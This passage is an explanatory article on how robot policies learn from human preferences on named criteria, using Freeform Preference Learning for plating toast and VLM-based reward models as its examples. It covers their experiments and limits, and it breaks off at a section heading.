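# Robot policies trained on fixed evaluation criteria and the criteria people add later

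## What does it mean that a robot policy was trained on a fixed set of criteria?

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. For an arm at a kitchen table, the observations are usually camera images and the actions are motor commands. Engineers usually fit this function to data rather than writing it by hand. Much of the data consists of trajectories, each of which records the observations and actions from one attempt at a task, in order.

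A robot can complete a task and still leave people dissatisfied, for example if it gets the toast to the plate slowly or tears off a corner. A criterion is any standard by which a person judges how the robot did the task, such as speed or tidiness. Some policies have inputs for a few criteria, so that a user can ask for more or less of each. A criterion with such an input is an axis of the policy. Designers choose the axes before they train the policy, but users may well think of other criteria after the robot arrives.

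In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate, either by scooping it up with a spatula or by gripping it directly. Their policy has five axes: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating. The user sets a number for each axis, such as 0.5 for speed and −0.8 for smoothness, and the policy receives these numbers as text after the instruction. If someone asks this robot to keep crumbs off the table, there is no number to raise, because none of the five axes covers crumbs on the table.

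Whether the robot can do anything with the request depends on several things that the word "new" runs together. Separating them requires some machinery.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, giving it a number called the reward after every action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the return as $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

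A video game's on-screen score can serve as the reward, but household tasks have no such score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a suitable reward for these tasks as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough substitute often produces behaviour that earns reward without satisfying anyone. They instead learned the reward from human judgements. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward for training a policy. A learned function that scores behaviour in this way is called a reward model. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

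The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each trajectory a score $r$ and makes the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose one attempt at plating toast has a score of 1.4 and another 0.4. The model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time, because the gap is 1 and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

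Training uses the same formula to infer the scores from people's recorded choices. Each choice adds a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the formula gives to the option the person chose. When two options' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored option and 1.31 if they chose the other. The training procedure adjusts the scores until the total penalty over all comparisons is small.

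Adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training, and warns against reading its raw output as an absolute measure of value. Torne and colleagues standardize the scores on each axis by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A request for 0.5 on speed then means an attempt that scores half a standard deviation above the average of their data.

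The model also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four that often fail in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, only the gap between two numbers matters, and judgements of different pairs are independent. The single-number assumption causes trouble in the toast task. One attempt picks up the slice with bare gripper fingers, which is unhygienic; another uses the spatula and drops the toast. Annotators have no good answer when asked which attempt was better overall, and Torne and colleagues attribute the poor performance of policies trained on overall preferences to the resulting noisy labels.

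Asking about one criterion at a time removes much of the difficulty. The formula stays the same, but each trajectory now has a separate score for each criterion, such as hygiene or speed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reward models for chatbots, which usually return one number for a whole answer. A robot reward model can also return one number at a time, if the question it is given names the criterion.

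### Weights and target scores

Once several criteria have scores of their own, a user needs some way of telling the policy which of them matter. One way is to state weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward by a list, $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$, with one entry per criterion. The user supplies weights $\mathbf{w}$ that sum to one, and the policy maximises the weighted sum

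$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m.$$

A hurried way of plating toast might score 10 for speed and 2 for hygiene, and a careful way 2 for speed and 10 for hygiene. With weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on hygiene, the hurried way wins 7.6 to 4.4. Swapping the weights makes the careful way win by the same margin.

A preference-conditioned policy takes a user's preferences, expressed as weights on the objectives, as an extra input, so each user doesn't need a separately trained policy. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trains one network over the whole range of weights and tests it with weights not used in training. The "adaptation" in the title means adapting to new weights on the same objectives.

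In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) worked with six simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Each robot's reward $\mathbf{r}$ had two entries, typically forward velocity and a penalty for control effort. They stored both entries with every step, so they could later reuse the step under different weights $\mathbf{w}$ by recomputing the weighted score $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. For the humanoid robot, the average weighted score over many settings of the weights rose from 323 to 1,613. But the method changes only the weights, and the criteria stay fixed. If a user began to care how loudly the humanoid walks, no choice of weights would help, because the stored steps contain no entry for noise.

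Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable trade-offs among the criteria they do include. Suppose a third way of plating toast scores 5 on both speed and hygiene. Neither of the other two beats it on both, so a reasonable person might choose it. But no set of weights would select it, because its weighted sum is always 5 and the better of the two extremes always scores at least 6. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general result: weighted sums reach only the convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. A robot that chose between the extremes by coin toss would average 6 on both criteria, but each breakfast would still be either hurried or careful.

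Other rules can select the middling way. One picks the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both counts and the weights are equal, this largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 for the middling way and 4 for each extreme. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use a smoothed version of this rule in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They prove, for models with finitely many states and actions, that each setting of the weights picks out exactly one combination of scores, and that small changes in the weights produce only small changes in that combination. Such rules are still the exception. According to Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, most research assumes either a single objective or that a simple linear combination will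 do. Nonlinear rules give better access to the trade-offs among the listed criteria, but they don't add criteria to the list.

The toast robot works the other way, with target scores. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) starts from the observation that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre score. The method labels every trajectory with the score it earned and trains the policy to reproduce the trajectory's actions given that score as an input. At run time, the user enters a high score. The training is ordinary supervised learning, which is easier to manage than most reinforcement learning, but in the paper's experiments the method performed significantly worse than the best methods of the time. Torne and colleagues extend the idea from one score to several.

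*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when luck affects the outcome, a policy asked for a high score favours actions that sometimes turn out very well over actions that do well on average. If flicking toast across the table lands it on the plate one time in five, those lucky flicks are among the fastest trajectories in the data, and asking for top speed will tend to make the policy flick the toast. The failed flicks do nothing to discourage this, because they carry a different label.

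Many current systems pass the scores as words and digits. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and answers questions about what it is shown. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a VLM. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction and produces actions.

The toast system uses a VLM as its reward model and a VLA as its policy, and they differ in how open they are to new criteria. The reward model's prompt is "What is the score for" followed by the name of any criterion. The policy was trained on prompts that always listed the same five axes. A user can add a sixth, such as crumbs, and give it a number, but nothing in the training connects that number to any way of moving the arm. Whether the VLA would still respond sensibly has to be tested.

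### Five things that "new" can mean

A request can be new to the toast robot in at least five ways, some of which cause much more trouble than others.

1. *A new level on a known axis.* The user asks for a speed of 3.0 when the fastest attempt in the data scored 2.1. Kumar and colleagues train only on scores that trajectories have actually earned, and hope that the policy generalises upwards. In their procedure the robot also keeps collecting fresh attempts with gradually higher targets, so it can check. A policy trained once on stored data has no such opportunity.

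2. *New words for a known criterion.* The policy learned "speed" and the user says "efficient". Torne and colleagues found annotators using different words for the same thing, which is one reason they chose a reward model that reads text.

3. *A new combination of known axes.* Every fast attempt in the data may be a careless one, and the user wants fast and careful. In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks a robot puts a nut on one of two pegs, and the data contained fast attempts for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. Asked for speed and the right peg together, their policy was faster there than any demonstration.

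4. *A criterion that nobody labelled, though the behaviour occurs in the data.* Some of the stored attempts may happen to carry the toast low and level and leave the table clean, while others scatter crumbs. The difference is there in the trajectories. No annotator was asked about it, so no score records it.

5. *A criterion whose behaviour is absent from the data.* If every attempt drops crumbs, and none shows the robot sweeping them up or sliding the plate under the tray, then no relabelling will turn up an example to imitate.

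The crumbs request belongs to the fourth or fifth kind, and we have to look at the trajectories to tell which, because the wording doesn't show it. Wording can also mislead about the second kind. In the toast task, using fingers instead of the spatula counted as unhygienic. A user who asks for a "clean" job may mean the table, but a system that files "clean" under hygiene will treat this new criterion as an old one in new words. It will then use the spatula correctly but leave the crumbs.

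### Judging a criterion and acting on it

Judging a criterion means saying how well a finished attempt met it, or which of two attempts met it better. Acting on a criterion means choosing each movement so that the attempt turns out well. People are often much better at judging than at acting. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. The backflip is one such task, since almost anyone can see whether the simulated robot has done one, but hardly anyone could work its joints to produce one.

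Machines have the same division, since the reward model evaluates and the policy acts. The toast system's reward model will return a number for "crumbs on the table", but that number may not be accurate. For the toast task, the model received every twentieth frame, at 128 by 128 pixels. If the outside camera's view covers a metre of table, one pixel covers about 8 millimetres, and most crumbs are smaller than that. Even a reliable number would only score what the arm had already done, and the policy would still have no input for it.

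The ability to judge a behaviour and the ability to perform it can fail separately, which distinguishes the last two kinds of novelty. When the data contains clean attempts that aren't labelled as clean, only judgement is missing. A person or a good enough model can score the old trajectories for crumbs, and those scores can be used to train a sixth axis. When every attempt leaves crumbs, even a flawless judge can only rank the untidy results, so the robot has to learn the behaviour from another source.

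## How does open-ended human feedback end up as a policy with fixed axes?

The people who judged the toast robot could use any criteria they liked, but the finished policy has inputs for only five. Torne and colleagues at Stanford University call their method Freeform Preference Learning. They start from the idea that people judge even a simple chore in many ways at once. They suggest that a good reward for setting a table would cover where the cutlery goes, how carefully the robot handles breakable plates, how fast it works and whether it points a knife at anyone nearby.

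The method first trains a reward model on people's comparisons, then uses the reward model's scores to train a policy. People can add criteria while the reward model is being trained, but the list is fixed once policy training starts.

### Comparing attempts on named criteria

In the toast task, an annotator watches videos of two complete attempts side by side. Torne and colleagues show complete attempts because short clips often come from different stages of a task, and it makes little sense to compare reaching for a spatula with setting down a slice of toast. The annotator types the criteria that seem to matter, then picks the better attempt on each one or marks the two as equal. The researchers drop the ties.

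One way to use the answers would be to train a separate reward model for each criterion. The researchers would then need the list in advance, and annotators who wrote "speed", "fast" and "efficient" would be supplying data to three different models. Torne and colleagues train a single model instead, starting from a pretrained VLM called Qwen 3.5 VL 4B. Its input is the question "What is the score for speed?", or the same question about another criterion, followed by images from the robot's two cameras at up to 20 moments of the attempt. At each moment the model outputs a number based on the question and the images so far. The sum of these numbers is the attempt's score on that criterion:

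$$r_\phi(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g_\phi(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $l$ is the name of the criterion, $o_{1:i}$ is the observations up to moment $i$, and $g_\phi$ is the network, with adjustable weights $\phi$. Because $g_\phi$ receives the earlier images, it can give a lower score to an attempt in which the gripper held the toast directly in its fingers, even if the toast looks fine on the plate.

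Training uses the Bradley-Terry penalty from the previous section, once for every criterion that the annotator judged:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K_{ij}} \log \sigma\Big((2y_k - 1)\big(r_\phi(\tau_i \mid l_k) - r_\phi(\tau_j \mid l_k)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the compared pairs of trajectories, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula for a gap of $x$. The label $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $\tau_i$ on criterion $l_k$ and 0 if they preferred $\tau_j$, so $2y_k - 1$ only sets the sign of the gap.

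Suppose an annotator judged attempt A faster and attempt B more hygienic, and the model currently scores A higher by 2 on speed and B higher by 0.5 on hygiene. The penalties are 0.13 for speed and 0.47 for hygiene. Both rankings match the annotator's, but the hygiene gap is smaller, so training pushes harder to widen it. If the annotator had to name one overall winner, one of the two judgements would be lost.

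The number of criteria, $K_{ij}$, is indexed by pair because it can vary between pairs. An annotator might judge one pair on three criteria and the next on six. If someone typed "crumbs on the table" as a new criterion on the last day of data collection, it would add a term to the sum, and the researchers wouldn't have to change the model.

Asking about separate criteria also seems to help the reward model identify when an attempt is going well. In one example of setting the table, the scores on the placement axes change around when the robot puts down each item, although nobody had marked where the steps begin and end. A reward model trained on overall preferences instead produced a large spike near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any major step. We can't tell from this one example how often the pattern holds.

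### From 41 labels to five axes

Before training the policy, the researchers have to choose a list of axes. Torne and colleagues allow either a person to pick representative names by hand or a program to summarise the annotators' vocabulary and remove the synonyms. For toast, annotators compared 295 pairs and made 1,477 judgements under 41 different labels, which the researchers sort into six topics. The three largest (quality of plating, hygiene and speed) each have a little over 280 mentions. Five of the six topics correspond to an axis of the policy. The sixth, damage to the environment, has no axis and seems to have come up only a handful of times.

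The reward model then scores every stored attempt on each of the five axes. The researchers standardise the scores axis by axis, as the previous section described, round them to one decimal place and write them into the policy's prompt. The prompt opens with the instruction "put the toast in the plate", and then lists the axes and scores on the same line, separated by commas. The paper's example contains these:

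| Axis, as worded in the prompt | Score | Compared with the average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.5 | somewhat faster |
| smooth | −0.8 | jerkier |
| destroying the toast | −1.5 | probably more damage to the toast |
| hygiene | −2.1 | much less hygienic |
| quality of plating | −0.2 | slightly worse on the plate |

The very low score for hygiene suggests an attempt in which the robot used its fingers. As with other reward-conditioned policies, the policy learns to reproduce the actions of each stored attempt, given the scores that the attempt earned:

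$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1, r_1,\; \dots,\; l_K, r_K\big)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each action $a_t$, given the robot's situation $s_t$ and the $K$ pairs of axis name and score. The loss is small when the policy assigns high probability to the actions in the stored data $\mathcal{D}$. Bad attempts stay in the data because the policy must be trained on both low and high scores for a change in score to change the movement.

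The real-robot policy starts from π0.5, a VLA with openly available weights. Fine-tuning continues its training on the paper's own data, adjusting all of its weights over 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. Every toast prompt lists the same five axes, so the policy is never trained on another phrase in any of those positions.

The policy depends on this training to interpret the axis scores. The annotators marked the attempt they preferred on each axis, so a high score on "destroying the toast" presumably means that the toast survived, although "destroying the toast: 2.0" would suggest the opposite in ordinary English. The policy can learn this convention from hundreds of thousands of examples. It has no examples for "crumbs on the table: 2.0", so the score could mean either a clean table or a messy one.

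Some criteria that annotators judged are missing from the example prompts. According to the description of the table-setting task, annotators compared attempts on speed, smoothness, carefulness, damage, formality and the placement of each item. The example prompt for that task contains only formality and the placement of the four items. The description of the cube task also mentions speed and smoothness, but its prompt contains only a score for each of three bowls. A user who wants the table set faster therefore has no speed score to raise, even though people may already have labelled attempts for speed and the reward model can take that word as input. The requirement that the knife not point at anyone is in neither the description of the axes nor the prompt.

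Torne and colleagues concluded that current VLAs can't respond to spoken or written feedback the way text and image models can. A new wish therefore has to reach their policy through its training data, although it would be simpler to tell the robot what was wrong and let it adjust.

In their simulated tasks, the criteria are fixed even earlier. The reward model there doesn't read text, so nobody can ask it about a new criterion such as noise or speed. It has one output for each axis and computes all of them at once, and the policy receives the scores as a list of numbers. The object-rearrangement task has five outputs: whether the robot placed the bread, placed the can, dropped the bread, dropped the can, and kept to the right order. To add a criterion, the researchers would have to change the network itself.

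### What a sixth axis would take

Torne and colleagues don't add an axis to a finished policy, but their procedure implies what doing so would involve. The following account is inferred from that procedure, and they haven't tested it.

Suppose the new criterion is crumbs on the table. If the reward model already judges crumbs reliably, the researchers can skip the labelling; otherwise, annotators have to go back to the videos. (The next section discusses whether such models can judge criteria outside their training.) Torne and colleagues found that annotators gave each freeform label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because an annotator who has watched two videos can answer several questions about them. Labelling a criterion added later doesn't save this time, since the annotator has to watch both videos again to answer a single question.

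The reward model next scores the stored toast data, which consists of 148 demonstrations and 128 attempts by earlier policies. This takes little compute because the model needs only one pass through each. The researchers standardise the 276 crumb scores and append a sixth name and number to every training prompt.

Then they have to fine-tune the policy again. In the paper this takes 30,000 steps, and the real-robot policies were trained on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A shorter run starting from the existing toast policy might be enough, but the paper doesn't test this. They would also have to check that the old axes still work, because the new training changes all the weights.

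All of this helps only if some of the 276 attempts left the table clean. Otherwise the robot needs new attempts to learn from.

New attempts can change the standardised scores of old ones, because those scores are relative to the data. Suppose raw speed scores have an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An attempt with a raw score of 2.4 then has a standardised score of 0.5. If later, faster attempts raise the average to 2.8 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the same attempt's standardised score falls to −0.5. A user who keeps asking for 0.5 will get a faster robot after the update.

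The method can run in rounds, and Torne and colleagues note that the list of axes can change and grow from one round to the next. In each round, the method collects preferences, retrains the reward model, extracts a list of axes, trains a policy and has the robot make new attempts for the next round. Each policy still has a fixed list, and a user at home has only the policy from the last round.

### What the experiments show

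The real-robot experiments used a Franka arm with two cameras. Besides plating toast, the arm had to fold a pair of shorts three times, lay a place setting of two plates, a cup and cutlery, and put a cube into one of three bowls. Torne and colleagues ran 20 attempts per method. They compared Freeform Preference Learning with simple imitation of the demonstrations, imitation that also uses the robot's own successful attempts, and two versions of ordinary preference learning. In both versions, annotators said only which attempt was better overall, and a policy then learned from that one score. One version used the same number of video pairs as Freeform Preference Learning, and the other aimed to use the same number of answers.

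| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitation, with added successes | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more answers | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

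The authors report a 38-point improvement, which is the difference between 0.75 and 0.37. Their abstract gives this figure for all six tasks, including the simulated ones, but the figure matches the average over the four real tasks.

Extra answers did little for overall preferences, which moved from 0.33 to 0.34. This supports the paper's explanation that people's overall judgements were ambiguous rather than too few. For the shorts, collecting the full number of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers stopped after giving this baseline more annotation time than their own method. On toast, both versions did worse than simple imitation.

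The cube task favours Freeform Preference Learning for reasons that have little to do with better learning. Its policy has a number for each bowl, so the researchers can tell it where to put the cube. The other policies have no such input, and choosing at random among three bowls is right a third of the time. Without this task, the averages are 0.73 and 0.40, so most of the advantage remains. With 20 attempts, individual results are imprecise. The standard error is about 0.1 for the toast and the shorts, so 0.55 against 0.30 on the shorts would not be convincing alone.

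The results on the simulated object-rearrangement task are more modest. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time, with a standard error of 9 points. The methods that relied on success and failure alone stayed below 20%, because the data contained few complete successes. But training on overall preferences reached 79%, with a standard error of 6 points, so the 5-point difference is well within the noise for three training runs.

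The other simulated task, with the nut and two pegs, has speed and choice of peg as its two axes. Its demonstrations contain no fast attempt for the right peg. The researchers ask each policy for the right peg, then also test it on the left peg.

| Method | Right peg: success | Steps | Throughput | Left peg: success | Steps | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | 1.00 | 253 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 242 | 1.24 |
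| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 0.89 | 396 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 377 | 0.78 |
| Overall preference, more answers | 0.95 | 392 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 391 | 0.74 |
| Weighted regression | 0.90 | 334 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 292 | 0.09 |

Throughput combines success with speed, and its values are roughly the number of successes per 300 simulation steps. Weighted regression uses the same per-axis scores as Freeform Preference Learning, but averages them into one number that determines how strongly the policy imitates each attempt. Its policy has no input for the choice of peg, and it nearly always fails when the researchers want the left one.

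Torne and colleagues describe their method, Freeform Preference Learning, as the only one that does well in both directions with a single policy, which is right for throughput. But the policies with overall preferences also put the nut on the correct peg at least 89% of the time in both directions, so the advantage of Freeform Preference Learning is mainly speed. It needs about 35% fewer steps. A low number for overall quality may have been enough to send the nut to the left peg, since the annotators were supposed to prefer the right. But with only one number, a user can't ask for the left peg and for speed separately.

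Fast placement on the right peg is impressive, but it is only a new combination of existing axes. The policy had inputs for speed and peg from the beginning, and it could presumably combine the quick reach and grasp from the left-peg attempts with the final placement from the right-peg ones. Someone who wanted the robot to lower the nut gently would need a third input, and the experiment did not test that case.

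This system also doesn't use language. Its policy was trained from scratch and receives two numbers and the positions of the objects. Its success in combining speed with a choice of peg is therefore not evidence that a VLA can work out how to act on an unfamiliar phrase.

### How the annotators' criteria changed

Annotators' criteria shifted as the robot learned. In the shorts task, they first judged mostly whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment. Torne and colleagues welcome this shift because it focuses each round of feedback on whatever the policy currently gets wrong.

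Improving the robot can also make its list of axes out of date. People don't care about wrinkles in shorts that the robot has failed to fold. Once it folds them well, they notice the wrinkles, and after that perhaps the way it tugs at the fabric. The method makes this worse because annotators compare each policy's attempts only at the start of the next round. The final policy has no next round, so whatever people would notice about it comes too late to become one of its axes.

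The strength of this evidence depends on whether annotators could write their own criteria for the shorts task, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage, it lists the shorts, setting the table and the cube as tasks with predefined axes, and only the toast task as having free labels. Elsewhere, it describes the shorts preferences as freeform, with axes written by the annotators. If the ten axes in the shorts prompt were fixed in advance, wrinkles and alignment were on the list from the start, and people only came to care about them more. If annotators typed the names themselves, they added new criteria as the policy improved.

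The released data supports free labels, though not decisively. The data vendor Claru lists 45 judgement axes for the shorts data in *fold_pants_preferences*, far more than ten. Its companion page, *plate_toast_preferences*, lists 43 for the toast task, where the paper has 41 and annotators certainly chose their own words. Many of the 45 may be synonyms, as they were for toast. The shorts listing also has 536 episodes, exactly twice the paper's combined total of 138 demonstrations and 130 robot attempts, so it may include rounds of collection outside the main comparison. Perhaps the authors used a fixed list for that comparison and free labels in a separate series of rounds, which would make both of their descriptions true.

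### Limits that the authors state, and one test they didn't run

Torne and colleagues name their policy's fixed set of axes as a limitation. They expect that extending the method to a variable set will become more promising as VLAs improve. One way to attempt this is by training policies on prompts with some parts left out, which a later section describes.

They mention two further limitations: collecting human preferences costs more than using methods that need no human labels, and someone has to choose the target scores when the robot is in use. Choosing them is difficult because five axes allow about 116 million different prompts if each score can run from −2.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and the toast data contains only 276 attempts. Many of those prompts combine scores in ways that resemble nothing in the data. Standardised scores show the user what counts as high on one axis, but not whether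 the robot can score high on all five in the same attempt. Each extra axis would make the target scores harder to choose.

None of the experiments tests a held-out criterion. In every steering test, the researchers changed scores on axes that had been in the policy's prompts or inputs throughout training. They didn't add a sixth phrase to the toast prompt, or replace "speed" with "efficient" to see whether the arm still sped up. They also don't report how accurately the reward model scores criteria missing from its training. They chose a language-reading model so that it could treat different names for the same criterion alike. Pretraining makes that plausible, but they don't report measuring it.

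## Can a reward model judge any criterion put into words?

Several groups besides Torne and colleagues have built judges that score a robot's behaviour against a sentence, and have tested them more widely. Most of these tests concern the robot's progress on its task. There is much less evidence on whether the judges can assess how carefully, quietly or tidily the robot worked.

Researchers have turned written criteria into scores by training a VLM on robot videos, by prompting a VLM without that training, and by having a language model write a program that computes the score.

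### Training a VLM on robot videos

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two VLMs, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to grade finished attempts. Each model receives a task description and a video of the whole attempt, and returns a whole number from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met).

Large collections of robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on those could learn to answer 5 every time. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from the successful videos. They kept a video, such as one of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, and changed the instruction. "Place pepper in the shelf" makes it a partial success, and an instruction to clean the pot makes it a failure. They also cut successful videos short and added several thousand attempts that people had scored. The full training set has about 45,000 examples.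 When they left out the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The RoboReward paper tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores, using task descriptions that don't occur in the training set. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini came close with 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, had 0.91. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so current general-purpose models may do better. Errors also varied widely between sets of videos. The larger RoboReward model's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

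Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning. The arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel or pull out a drawer, and it received one reward at the end of each attempt. They ran 20 trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
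| Human | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the size of the gap between RoboReward and the human is uncertain, but a rise from one success in 20 to ten in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model had not seen either task in training. A reward model that reads language can therefore be accurate enough to teach a robot an unfamiliar task, at least when the criterion is as simple as whether the monkey ended up on the towel.

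Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate models from the same VLM to score an attempt while it is under way as well as at the end. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and one says whether the task is complete. The training labels are based on each frame's position in its video, so nobody has to annotate anything. For example, a frame 30% of the way through a successful video gets a progress label of 0.3. The videos come from 24 sources, including robots, people handling objects and simulators. Training raised the share of progress ratings within 0.2 of the label from 42% to 51%. It made almost no difference to judgements of completion, which were right 69% of the time before and after.

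*Robometer* (2026), by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, presents one model that learns to predict progress, success and which of two attempts is better, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Questioning an untrained VLM

Open VLMs do poorly when shown a video and asked what percentage of the task is done, even though VLMs already encode a good deal of information about what finished tasks look like. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that the models have trouble producing numbers, and that they interpret the videos better than their answers suggest.

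Their method avoids asking for a number. The prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the named task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t},\, x)$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to moment $t$ and $x$ is the instruction. If the probability rises from 0.02 near the start of an attempt to 0.60 at the end, the score rises from −3.9 to −0.5.

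Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 130 real tasks on four robot platforms. They used successful attempts at 113 of the tasks to measure the rank correlation between the score and elapsed time, which is 1 if the score never falls during an attempt. An 8-billion-parameter open model reached 0.94 with their method, but only 0.32 when asked to write down progress values for shuffled frames. Robometer reached 0.86.

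A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored finished videos against the instructions for other tasks, to see whether the right instruction got the higher score. They report that the score depends on the instruction and that elapsed time alone doesn't explain it.

The method would let a user replace the statement about the task with one about another criterion, such as "the robot kept the crumbs off the table", and read off the probability of "True". But Chen and colleagues' instruction test swaps one task for another, so it doesn't show whether that probability would be higher when the robot did keep the crumbs off the table. Zhang and colleagues advise treating scores from untrained models as a rough prior based on meaning, which often needs rescaling before it can serve as a reward.

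### Writing the judge as a program

A reward can also be a short program. Text2Reward used a language model to translate a task description into reward code, and Eureka added a loop that revises the code according to how well the resulting policies perform. Both systems assume that the goal doesn't change. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues designed *ROSETTA* to use the remarks people make while watching a robot, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down."

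Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model that also reads images (GPT-4o) receives the remark, a record of the robot's last attempt and the person's earlier remarks. It works out what words like "it" refer to and which earlier wishes still apply.
2. The same model breaks the new goal into stages, each with its own reward.
3. A second model (o1-mini) writes the reward code, using the variables available in the simulator.
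4. Reinforcement learning trains policies on several versions of the code, and the person picks the video they like best.

For the remark about speed, the code reads a velocity from the simulator and subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed is above 0.02. This new criterion about how the robot does the task can be written as a line of arithmetic because the simulator already records velocity.

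Srivastava and colleagues collected 116 preferences from hired annotators, in 35 sequences across five simulated settings. Many preferences concern the goal, such as which cube goes on top, but some ask for slower or smoother movement. The system was not trained on any of them. Annotators were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old in 86% of cases.

The researchers separately measured whether the code matched the meaning of the preference and whether a policy could learn from the code. Roboticists read the code and rated the match at 78% on average. The trained policies succeeded 87% of the time by the code's definition of success.

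These measures can disagree badly. When an annotator used unusual phrasing, the system sometimes returned the old reward almost unchanged. The policy then had a high success rate, but at the old goal. In another case, an annotator asked the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin. The annotator chose a video of a gentle push that didn't get the ball there, from a policy with a success rate of zero. The policies with high success rates had picked the ball up and placed it at the target. The annotator cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up, but the code gave more weight to where it ended up. Across all the preferences, annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

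A reward program can use only the quantities available to it. A simulator provides the position and velocity of every object, but in a real kitchen these have to be measured. In their real-robot test, Srivastava and colleagues used a camera to track the positions of three cubes. The policies succeeded 72.5% of the time after one preference and 80% after two, and the paper's example preferences are about how to arrange the cubes. A reward program couldn't judge a criterion about crumbs without a way to detect them.

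### How much of this covers manner?

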